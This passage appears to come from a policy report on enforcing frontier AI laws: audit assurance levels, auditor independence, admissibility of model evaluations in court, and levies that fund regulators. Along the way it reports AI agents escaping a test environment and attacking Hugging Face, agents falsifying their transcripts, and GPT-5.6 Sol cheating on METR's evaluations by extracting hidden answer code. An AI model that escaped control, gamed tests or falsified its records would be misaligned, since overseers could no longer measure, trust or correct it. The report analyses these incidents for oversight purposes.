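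None of these state laws specifies how certain an auditor must be. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at every level would need some non-public information. Depending on the scope and level, that could include the model's internals, training processes, governance records, the allocation of computing power, and interviews with staff.

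At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and draws conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. A reader can have some confidence in what the auditor tested, but has to assume that the company's information was honest and complete.

At Level 2, the auditor gets more access to non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. The auditor also examines risks across the whole company, including those from models the company uses only internally, so readers can be more confident that there isn't a problem elsewhere when one product gets a good result. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

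An auditor at level 3 would take even fewer of the company's claims for granted, but only level 4 rules out significant deception. Neither level is feasible yet, so an enforcer should not treat any current audit as proof that a developer hid nothing.

An auditor who accepted OpenAI's first, incomplete set of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack could have reported accurately on them and still missed most of what happened.

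Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few established standards, so the attorney general will have to judge each audit from its description of methods and evidence. An assurance level on the cover would make this easier, provided someone other than the developer and its auditor checked it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many contributors who work at organisations that test AI or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the practical problems well, but some of their employers would benefit if more developers had to buy audits.

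### When the client chooses the auditor

The main objection to these audits is that auditors who criticise a developer may lose its business. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. The risk is greater when there are only a few large developers, because losing one client could ruin a small auditor.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide unusually good evidence for this objection. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements and found that, under this arrangement, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

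The economists also ran a two-year experiment in which some plants got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment alone can't be determined from it.

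AI auditors might behave differently from auditors who measure factory smoke, because frontier developers are more visible than factories and a false report could destroy a specialist auditor's reputation. But an auditor can depend on a developer for access as well as for money, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation.

Goyal and colleagues describe a related trade-off. A few evaluators embedded in companies get deep access, while a larger group of outside auditors is more independent but sees less. An enforcer could use both and have the outside auditors check whether the embedded evaluators' reports were complete.

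### Making auditors more independent

The most direct remedy is for the regulator to assign the auditor, much as the European Commission can appoint experts to test a model. The developer could still pay through a levy, but it would not choose the auditor. A regulator with few specialists might struggle to pick the best auditor, but it could draw one at random from an approved list, such as the one California plans. Finding enough qualified auditors with no ties to the developer would be difficult.

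An enforcer without enough staff to repeat a whole audit could hire a second expert to check ten of the auditor's findings, chosen at random after the audit ended. The auditor wouldn't know in advance which findings would be checked, so even a small check could discourage careless work. It is easy to check a recorded filter setting but much harder to check a judgement that the remaining risk is "acceptable".

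Regulators could also require developers to change auditors every few years. A new auditor might find what the previous one missed, and rotation limits how much future income an auditor can protect by being lenient. But each new auditor has to learn the developer's systems, and developers might end up rotating among the same three or four organisations. American financial rules compromise by requiring the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years while letting the company keep the same firm. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

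If a state could fine auditors for signing reports they knew were false, they would have more reason to resist pressure from a client. Liability for honest mistakes is riskier, because a small nonprofit might refuse the work or fill its report with so many qualifications that nobody could use it. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. They also want an oversight body, modelled on the one for American accounting firms, that could revoke auditors' accreditation.

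### How much of a report to publish

If auditors have to publish their reports, outside experts can compare them and notice when one auditor never finds a problem. Customers and journalists also learn about failures that an enforcer lacks the staff or interest to pursue. Under AB 1405, by contrast, the auditor only has to give its report to the developer, so the public may never learn that a voluntary audit went badly.

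Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. A precise account of how agents escaped from a test environment could help someone else repeat the attack. Publication may also make staff less candid and auditors more cautious in their wording. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing summaries or redacted versions and giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

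In Illinois, developers publish redacted reports, but the attorney general doesn't automatically receive the full versions, so it's harder to discover when a developer has redacted too much. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret. If a developer blacks out a whole section on monitoring and gives only "trade secrets" as the reason, a lawyer could question that without technical help. Failing to publish a "compliant document" is a breach, so the attorney general could also argue that an over-redacted report doesn't count as one.

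### A certificate as protection from lawsuits

Some supporters of private oversight would reward developers for accepting it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from tort liability (civil claims for harm) when customers misused their models.

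Ball argues that a traditional regulator would be too slow for such a fast-moving technology, and that competing private bodies could try out different standards. The protection would make developers' legal costs more predictable and give them a reason to admit outside examiners even if no law required it.

However, a developer that can choose among competing certifiers may choose the most lenient. Ball's proposal guards against this, partly through government oversight of the certifiers, but that oversight would require some of the technical expertise that enforcers lack. Fewer lawsuits would also mean less evidence, because if a certificate blocks a case early enough, nobody hires experts like those who examined Toyota's software for the plaintiffs in *Bookout*.

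The protection Ball proposes would not block most of the enforcement cases described so far, because it excludes consumer-protection law and covers only misuse by customers. OpenAI's own tests led to the attack on Hugging Face, so a certificate would not have protected the company from California's suit.

California considered something similar. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, as the source of the bill. According to a summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an early version might have protected certified developers in civil suits. The final law is much weaker. In a lawsuit claiming that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an auditor followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The rule probably doesn't apply to penalty cases in which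 nobody was harmed.

An audit can still help a developer even if it gives no formal legal protection. A developer that repeated its auditor's finding that a filter worked could rely on the good-faith exception in SB 53 or the Illinois law. If the auditor had warned that the filter was off and the developer kept claiming it was running, the audit report would probably defeat that defence.

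## Getting technical evidence accepted in court

A judge can refuse to hear an enforcer's technical evidence. American judges check whether an expert's method is reliable enough, and hearsay rules limit which reports a side can use without calling their authors to testify. In the EU, the European Commission weighs the evidence itself, and judges review its work only if the developer challenges the decision. No court is known to have ruled on a safety evaluation of a frontier model, so the best guides are cases about drugs, dental implants, voice recordings and computer chips.

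### The federal test

Federal judges follow the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), a case brought for two children with serious birth defects. Their families blamed Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug the mothers had taken. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier data. The lower courts rejected these experts because scientists did not "generally accept" their methods.

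The Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance was only one factor. A judge should also consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether standards control its use.

The evidence must also "fit" the dispute. In the Court's example, the phases of the moon can help prove that a night was dark, but not that somebody behaved irrationally that night. Similarly, a test of how well a model writes software wouldn't help prove that its biology filter was off.

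Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), the side that offers an expert must show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

The words "more likely than not" were added in 2023. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, many courts had left doubts about reliability to the jury when the judge should have resolved them first. The amendment also changed the last condition. A marked-up text from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces shows that the old version required the expert to have "reliably applied" the method, while the new one applies to the opinion itself.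 If an expert's data support "between 5 and 40 hours", testimony of "11 hours" could therefore be challenged.

Overstatement was already a concern in forensic science. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* reports that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a project for the president's science advisers, asked for standards to ensure that forensic experts gave valid testimony and didn't exaggerate.

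### California's two tests

The state's suit against OpenAI is in a California court, which applies different rules. The main one comes from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental-implant company sued the university for breaking an agreement to run a clinical trial. The company's expert estimated its lost profits at about $200 million to over $1 billion, although it had earned only about $100,000 in 1998. He compared the company with the market leaders, and the amount depended on how innovative the jurors thought the implant was.

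The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge rightly excluded this testimony. A judge must keep out an opinion if it is speculative, if experts can't reasonably rely on the material behind it, or if the material doesn't support the expert's reasoning. But the judge may not exclude an opinion just because another expert's is more convincing.

The second test, from *People v. Kelly* (1976), applies only to new scientific techniques. The side offering the evidence must prove that scientists in the field generally accept the technique, that the witness is qualified, and that the tester followed the correct procedures. California kept this test after *Daubert*, so a federal court could admit evidence from a new technique that a California court would exclude.

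*Kelly* was about voiceprints, which police used to identify speakers from recordings. The only witness on scientific acceptance was a police examiner who had built his career on the technique, and the court doubted that he could speak impartially for other scientists. METR's staff could face the same objection if they testified that specialists accept their own measure. The state should call academics who have no stake in the measure.

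A state could argue that *Kelly* doesn't apply to most model tests, because setting tasks and counting successes is not new. That argument would be much weaker for a probe that detects lies from a model's hidden layers. *Kelly*'s general-acceptance test comes from a 1923 case in which a court rejected an early lie detector.

Admissibility will probably matter less in the OpenAI suit than in a jury trial. California judges decide Unfair Competition Law claims without a jury, so a judge who doubts a test may admit it and give it little weight. An appeals court could still reverse a judgment that rests on speculation.

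### METR's three figures

METR defines a model's "time horizon" as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, but the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

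Suppose OpenAI had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. This promise is hypothetical, but the figures come from METR.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | OpenAI |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The state |
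| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | The state |

The state would argue that cheating should count, because a model that can break into a test's hidden files has shown real skill, and an attacker wouldn't care how the model reached the goal. OpenAI would reply that a model that steals the answer hasn't done the work. A task that takes a person 100 hours might take only minutes to cheat on, so success by cheating is weak evidence that the model can work for long periods.

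To show that the method has been tested, the state can point out that METR has used it on many models. OpenAI can answer that scoring the same data in three ways was also a test, which the method failed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

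The error rate is a problem for both sides. The top of the interval is eight times the bottom even under METR's standard rule, and nearly 900 times the bottom if the cheating attempts are left out. Neither interval includes the uncertainty over how to score cheating, and that choice changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. OpenAI couldn't use the 11.3-hour figure to prove that its model was below the threshold, because 24 hours lies inside the standard-rule interval, but it doesn't have to prove this because the state has the burden of proof.

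OpenAI's best argument is about standards. METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure, so the state would have to explain why it wanted an exception here. The state could reply that one organisation's rule is not a professional standard. METR also acknowledges that its prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

The state could probably find specialists who accept time horizons in general, but it would struggle to find one who would defend these numbers, because METR wrote that none of them was a "robust measurement". METR added that 270 hours is well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results, and that excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. A judge could exclude the 71-hour figure because of the missing data alone, since Rule 702 requires sufficient data.

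A federal judge would probably exclude the two higher figures as proof that the model's time horizon had passed 24 hours, and might admit the lowest one with its interval. A California judge could reach the same result under *Sargon*. Like the implant company's lost profits in that case, the time horizon depends on a choice that can't be settled from the data.

The state could still use METR's work to prove that the model cheated. A METR engineer could explain to the court the transcript in which the model extracted the hidden code, without relying on a statistical estimate. If a developer had claimed that its model stays within its instructions, a few such transcripts would be better evidence than any time-horizon estimate.

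OpenAI would also have trouble presenting METR as a fully independent witness, because the state's lawyers would ask about METR's ties to OpenAI. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR wrote that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information.

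### Errors in the tests themselves

Benchmarks can also contain wrong answers. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues checked questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge, and estimated that about 6.5% contained errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined.

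Because MMLU's answer key contains errors, a model that answered every question correctly could score as low as 93% or 94%. A low score on the virology questions might mean that the answer key was wrong, so a developer couldn't rely on it to prove that its model lacks dangerous knowledge.

An enforcer can prepare for the question of whether anyone checked the test by having its expert check a random sample of tasks before the trial. If the expert checks 100 tasks and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. If there are errors, the expert can remove the faulty tasks and see whether the conclusion changes. This is much cheaper than repeating the evaluation.

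### Documents and hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't question the person who made the statement. The many exceptions determine which documents an enforcer can use without calling a witness.

The developer's own documents are the easiest evidence to get accepted. If the state accuses a developer of making a false claim in a system card, the card isn't hearsay, because the state is using it only to prove that the developer made the claim. If the state wants to prove that something in the card is true, it can usually rely on an exception for the opposing party's statements. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company is treating Sol as "High capability" in cybersecurity. The state could use that against OpenAI, though treating a model as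 High is not quite an admission that it is High. The exception should also cover OpenAI's alleged admission to the California Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times.

A developer can't use this exception for its own benefit. To prove that the results in its system card are true, it would normally have to call the people who ran the tests, and the state could question them.

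Employees' messages are harder to use in California than in federal court. Suppose an engineer writes in a work chat that a filter is off. In federal court, the company's opponent can use the message to prove that the filter was off if it concerned the engineer's job. California requires that the company had authorised the employee to speak for it, which usually means someone senior. Without that authorisation, the state could still use the message to show that the company had been warned, since it would not be using it to prove that the filter was off.

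Automatic logs are usually not hearsay, because no person made a statement. The California Supreme Court took this view of red-light cameras in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI output, since nobody can cross-examine a machine. A court would probably treat an agent's written reasoning the same way, but the state would still have to show that the transcript was genuine. That could be contentious, because some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their transcripts.

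An outside body's report is hearsay if the state offers it to prove that its results are true. METR's researchers would probably have to testify, and so might the specialists who carried out a private audit. If a developer repeats an outside result in its system card and accepts it as true, the state may be able to treat the result as the developer's own statement. Government reports have a separate hearsay exception. In civil cases, federal courts often admit factual findings from official investigations. California's exception is narrower and may not cover an agency's conclusions about what a model can do.

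The state can't avoid these limits by hiring an expert to repeat the report's findings. Federal Rule of Evidence 703 lets experts rely on hearsay if others in their field reasonably would, but strictly limits what they can tell the jury about it. In *People v. Sanchez* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that experts can't present hearsay about the facts of a particular case as true unless those facts are proved separately or an exception applies. Under that rule, an expert could explain what a time horizon is but couldn't just repeat METR's figure for Sol. The state should therefore secure the testers' cooperation early, or have its own expert repeat the important parts of the test.

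### Expert help for the judge

When two experts disagree about a model, a judge may be no better than an attorney general at telling who is right. American courts can get help in three ways.

A judge can appoint a neutral expert, who writes a report and answers questions from both sides. In 1996, a federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the medical research. About two years later, they reported that the research did not show that the implants caused the diseases at issue. Their report carried weight partly because neither side had chosen them. But a developer might withdraw an AI model before a similar panel could report on it.

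Judges rarely use their power to appoint a neutral expert. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found in a 1993 study for the Federal Judicial Center that only about a fifth of federal judges had ever appointed one. Many felt that the parties should present the evidence. A neutral expert on frontier AI would also be hard to find, and jurors may simply adopt that expert's view.

A special master, called a referee in California, handles part of a case for the judge. A master with technical knowledge could supervise a search of a developer's logs or decide whether a redaction protects a trade secret. But a judge can't hand the central dispute to a master without the parties' consent. In 1997 a federal judge asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig to propose findings on whether Microsoft had broken an antitrust settlement. An appeals court cancelled the appointment the following year, partly because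 that question was the judge's to decide.

Federal judges can also appoint a technical adviser, who explains concepts to the judge in private. An adviser could explain why fine-tuning reveals abilities that ordinary questions don't, but isn't supposed to give evidence or decide disputed facts. The parties usually can't question the adviser, so they may never find out if the adviser told the judge something wrong. They can reduce this risk by asking the judge for the advice in writing.

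### A stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

An enforcer that used an AI system to search 100,000 transcripts for signs of deception might want to show the court the results without calling anyone who understands the system. Proposed federal Rule 707 would make this difficult by requiring AI output that amounts to an expert opinion to meet the same reliability standards as a human expert's testimony.

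The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After public comment, the committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance it. The committee revised the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, the party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

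On 15 October, the committee consulted outside experts, who struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules. Even if the committee revives Rule 707, the rule couldn't take effect for over three years, according to a May estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

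The rule would not bind California's state courts, and it would probably matter less to enforcers than its title suggests. Rule 702 already applies when an expert uses AI to read transcripts and then testifies. If the state shows a court a model's dangerous answer, it is offering that answer as an example of what the model did, not as an expert opinion.

Even so, the committee's draft notes are a useful checklist for an enforcer that uses AI to sort evidence. They suggest that judges consider whether someone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the opposing side can examine it.

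The committee also has a draft rule on deepfakes, which could matter if an insider brings a screenshot of a chat and the developer calls it a fake. Under the draft, the developer would first have to produce evidence that someone fabricated the screenshot with AI. The state would then have to prove that the screenshot was more likely than not genuine. The committee hasn't decided whether courts need this rule. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

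### Answering the Commission

Before the European Commission fines a developer, it has to send the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer can reply in writing with evidence. Under the Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, the reply can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. The developer has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more. Because 21 days is very little time to repeat a complicated test, a developer would be wise to start collecting evidence when the first questions arrive.

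Once it has the findings, the developer can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives every document the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts the developer has named in advance can see the rest of the file unredacted. They can't be the developer's employees, and they may not tell the developer what the confidential documents contain. Within a week of getting access, they can ask the Commission to give the developer a non-confidential version of a document, but the Commission will do so only if the developer can't properly defend itself without it.

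This protects other companies' secrets, but it could make technical errors harder to find. Suppose the Commission's evidence includes a rival's confidential test of the developer's model. The developer's engineers know the model best and might notice at once that the rival had used the wrong settings, but they might see only a redacted copy. An outside expert would see the settings but might not know they were wrong.

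A developer also needs access to the file to check the Commission's own tests, particularly if the Commission made the developer disable its logs. But the right of access doesn't cover internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel, and the regulation doesn't specify whether an appointed expert's raw test data count as internal. If the Commission relied on a test but withheld the prompts and outputs, the developer would have a strong argument that it couldn't defend itself.

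The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. If a developer restored a missing filter on 20 March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032. A request for information in February 2030 would restart the five years and move the deadline to February 2035, but no series of requests could extend it past March 2037. The period pauses while a challenge to the Commission's decision is before the EU courts. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

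### How closely EU judges look

A developer that challenges a fine starts in the EU's General Court and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. These courts, which have no equivalent of *Daubert*, generally admit evidence of any kind and then decide how reliable it is.

The leading case on complex evidence is *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). The Commission had blocked a merger between a maker of drink cartons and a maker of equipment for plastic bottles because it predicted that the deal would harm competition. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. It accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters, but held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant information, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusions. In *Microsoft v Commission* (2007), the General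 Court applied the same approach to complex technical assessments.

If the Commission fined OpenAI based on METR's 71-hour figure and left out the 11.3-hour one, the decision would probably fail this review for omitting relevant information. If the Commission discussed all three figures and explained why it preferred one, judges might defer to it more. They would still ask how a figure that METR itself didn't trust could support a fine.

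Later judgments have made the review stricter. In cartel cases in 2011, the Court of Justice held that judges can't use the Commission's discretion as a reason to avoid examining the law and facts in depth. In 2009 the Commission had fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion over rebates to computer makers, using an economic test to show that an equally efficient rival couldn't have matched the rebates. After this kind of in-depth examination, the General Court found errors in how the Commission had carried out the test and cancelled the fine in 2022.

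The EU courts can appoint their own experts but rarely do, so they depend mainly on the two sides to expose such errors. In *Intel*, that process ended only in October 2024, 15 years after the fine, when the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's final appeal.

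## Charging developers for the cost of oversight

An enforcer has to pay its experts whether or not it wins a case. An investigation that finds no breach brings in no money, and even a successful one can spend years in the courts. The money for technical work therefore has to come from taxpayers, a levy on all regulated companies, or a bill to the company under investigation.

Suppose the attorney general in the case of the missing filter needs six specialists for four months, at a hypothetical cost of $800,000. If taxpayers fund the work, the money comes out of the office's general budget, which developers don't control but the legislature can cut. The office also has to weigh the filter case against a dozen simpler fraud cases it could pursue for the same money, and will often pass over hard technical cases as a result.

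If five large developers share the cost through a levy, each pays $160,000 on average, whether or not it did anything wrong. The regulator can hire permanent staff before an incident, and its income doesn't depend on which company it investigates. But its budget for the year is still fixed, so a second big investigation may have to wait.

If the developer under investigation pays the full cost of a review, the office's budget hardly limits what it can examine. This helps most when the office has no technologists. But the developer would owe nearly as much as SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, even if the review found that the filter had been on all along. A regulator that doesn't pay for its reviews may also order too many, or prefer to investigate developers that can afford them.

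### What the AI laws allow

From 1 January 2027, New York's amended RAISE Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or running a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the oversight office's costs, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The office divides these costs proportionately among the developers.

Each developer's proportionate share depends on the measure used to divide the cost. If the office cost $10 million a year, five developers paying equally would owe $2 million each, while a split by revenue could leave one company paying half. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, has broad authority to make rules under the act. The department will presumably use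 that authority to settle the details before it sends the first bills.

The levy pays for the office, but only the attorney general can sue over a missing filter. An engineer paid from the levy would therefore work for a different agency from the lawyers who need her most. She could still help them by analysing incident reports before the office forwards them. California's SB 53 has no levy, so the attorney general's planned AI specialists have to compete for money with the rest of his office.

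The EU's AI Act doesn't charge developers of general-purpose models for supervision. The European Commission pays members of its scientific panel only for tasks that the AI Office has requested and the Commission has appointed them to carry out. The panel's rules provide no pay for work that members start themselves, including any qualified alert they prepare unasked. If members concentrate on paid work, the panel will mostly examine what the AI Office asks it to.

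Those rules don't cover pay for experts the Commission appoints to test a model under Article 92. If the Commission hires them through procurement, it pays them from its own budget, and Article 92 doesn't require the developer to repay the cost, even if the test proves a breach.

Under the Commission's 2025 proposal for amending the AI Act, companies would have paid a fee when they needed the Commission to test certain high-risk AI systems before sale. The fee would have covered the approval of finished products and wouldn't have paid for an investigation of a general-purpose model.

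### An expert at the company's expense

British financial regulators can make an individual company pay for an expert to review it. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority can order a report by a "skilled person", usually a consultancy, accounting firm or law firm. The company normally hires the expert, but the regulator must nominate or approve the choice and decides what the report must cover. The regulator can also appoint the expert itself and charge the company. It can order a report without first proving or even alleging a breach.

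In a typical recent year, the FCA has ordered several dozen of these reports, and firms have paid tens of millions of pounds for them. A report commonly costs hundreds of thousands of pounds, and the largest have cost several million.

The Online Safety Act 2023 gave a similar power to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Ofcom can use a skilled person to examine a possible failure by an online service, or to understand how likely a failure is, and the service has to pay the expert. No comparable series of figures exists for Ofcom yet, because the act's main safety duties only took effect in 2025.

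With a power like this, a state attorney general could choose a specialist to examine the filter's configuration records, then send the developer the bill. The office would need to write good questions and understand the answers, but it wouldn't need an engineer on its staff. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer chooses its own auditor.

Even a good expert report can't support a penalty if the conduct it describes broke no legal duty. The FCA ordered a skilled-person review of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, and the reviewers found widespread inappropriate treatment. But much of this lending was unregulated, and in 2018 the FCA concluded that it couldn't discipline the bank. An AI enforcer could have the same problem if an expert finds that a developer's testing was reckless but broke no promise in its safety framework.

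Costs can also escalate when the regulator isn't paying. In 2011, American bank regulators ordered 14 mortgage companies to hire consultants to look for errors in past foreclosures. By early 2013 the consultants had charged about $2 billion, and the regulators replaced most of the unfinished reviews with direct payments to borrowers. An enforcer could avoid much of this by agreeing a budget with the expert in advance and starting with a narrow question, such as whether a particular filter was on between two dates.

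### How the EU charges the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has the most developed levy on technology companies. The European Commission supervises services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges their owners a yearly fee. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets the rules for the fee.

Each year the Commission estimates the following year's supervision costs and divides them among the services according to their number of users. A service with 45 to 54.9 million users has a coefficient of 1, and each further 10 million users add 0.2. The Commission multiplies the coefficient by the fraction of the year in which the service was on its list. A service's share of the total is its result divided by the sum of all the services' results.

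No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit from the previous year, so a company that made a loss pays nothing, and the others have to cover its share. Suppose three companies each owned one service, with coefficients of 5, 3.2 and 1.8, and together had to pay €50 million. They would owe €25 million, €16 million and €9 million. If the second company had made a loss, the other two would cover its €16 million, bringing their payments to about €36.8 million and €13.2 million, unless they reached their own limits.

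On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA, and it must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026), which would give it a fee coefficient of 3.2. But if OpenAI made a loss in 2026, it would owe no fee in 2027, and companies such as Google and Meta would pay to supervise a competitor. The fee covers only work under the DSA, so the Commission couldn't spend it on testing OpenAI's models under the AI Act.

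Another EU levy, on critical technology suppliers to the financial sector, applies even to loss-making companies because the European Commission sets it in proportion to each supplier's turnover from those services in the EU. The Commission's list of chargeable costs includes advice from independent experts. Turnover would probably suit frontier AI better than profit, since a developer can have billions in revenue and still make a loss.

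### What the money bought

The European Commission spent €42.6 million from the DSA fee in 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

| Spending in 2025 | € million |
|---|---|
| Staff, equivalent to about 138 people working full time | 21.2 |
| Technical support and outside expertise | 9.6 |
| Computing services from other Commission departments | 4.6 |
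| External contractors, nearly all IT specialists | 3.6 |
| Databases, forensic equipment and other tools | 2.8 |
| Meetings, travel and recruitment | 0.8 |

The technical support included €1 million for the Commission's own centre for the study of algorithms and about €3.5 million for nine outside contracts on subjects such as recommendation systems and financial scams. An enforcer without specialists needs this kind of help, and the Commission could buy it without first winning a case.

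The Commission had planned to spend €58.2 million, but staff costs were about €8 million below the forecast because it hired people later than expected. A regulator can therefore have levy money for posts it has not yet filled. About two-thirds of the staff time came from contract agents, who each cost the Commission an average of €126,839 a year including overheads. A frontier developer can pay an experienced engineer several times as much, so an AI regulator might have to spend much of its levy on outside experts or get permission to pay more than normal public salaries.

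The Commission has to reduce its cost estimate for 2027 by the €15.7 million it didn't spend. This protects companies from overpaying, but it also stops the Commission from building up a reserve for an unexpectedly expensive investigation. If it overspends, it can recover the difference only through a later fee.

### Meta and TikTok go to court

Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, for 2023, and won in the EU's General Court on 10 September 2025. They disputed how the Commission had counted users.

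In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), TikTok argued before the General Court of the European Union that the Commission should have relied on the numbers that companies reported themselves. The Commission had found those numbers hard to compare, because companies counted in different ways and some kept their methods confidential. It therefore applied one method to all of them, using data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. The judges accepted this approach. A fee divided among several companies depends on their relative size, so the Commission had good reason to measure them all in the same way.

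The Commission had attached its method for counting users to the individual decisions that told each company what to pay. The judges held that counting users was an essential part of setting the fee, so the DSA required the Commission to explain the method in a delegated act instead. A delegated act is a general regulation. The Commission must consult national experts on it, and the European Parliament or the Council of national governments can block it. The Commission's delegated act listed possible sources of user numbers but didn't explain how to calculate them. The Commission argued that a detailed method would need updating every year, but the judges weren't persuaded.

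The court annulled both companies' fee decisions but let the Commission keep the money temporarily. The judges had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and they feared that refunds would leave the Commission without the means to supervise anyone. They gave it up to 12 months from when the judgments became final to correct the error. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on both cases, describes the same outcome for Meta.

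The 12 months didn't start that autumn, because the Commission appealed. It filed its appeal in the Meta case on 20 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*), and both judgments were still under appeal in March 2026. In February 2026, *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had made the new counting method a lower priority.

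In late 2025 the European Commission levied another €54.8 million in fees. Every company paid on time, but many also sued. Euronews (2025) counted five pending cases over the fee in March 2025, from Meta, TikTok and Google. A year later the Commission listed eleven, with Amazon, Zalando and the adult site Stripchat among the new challengers. Meta and TikTok had challenged their fees for all three years.

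The fees are too small to explain all this litigation. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), while it earns tens of billions a year. A fee case costs such a company little and lets it attack its supervisor's methods without defending its own conduct.

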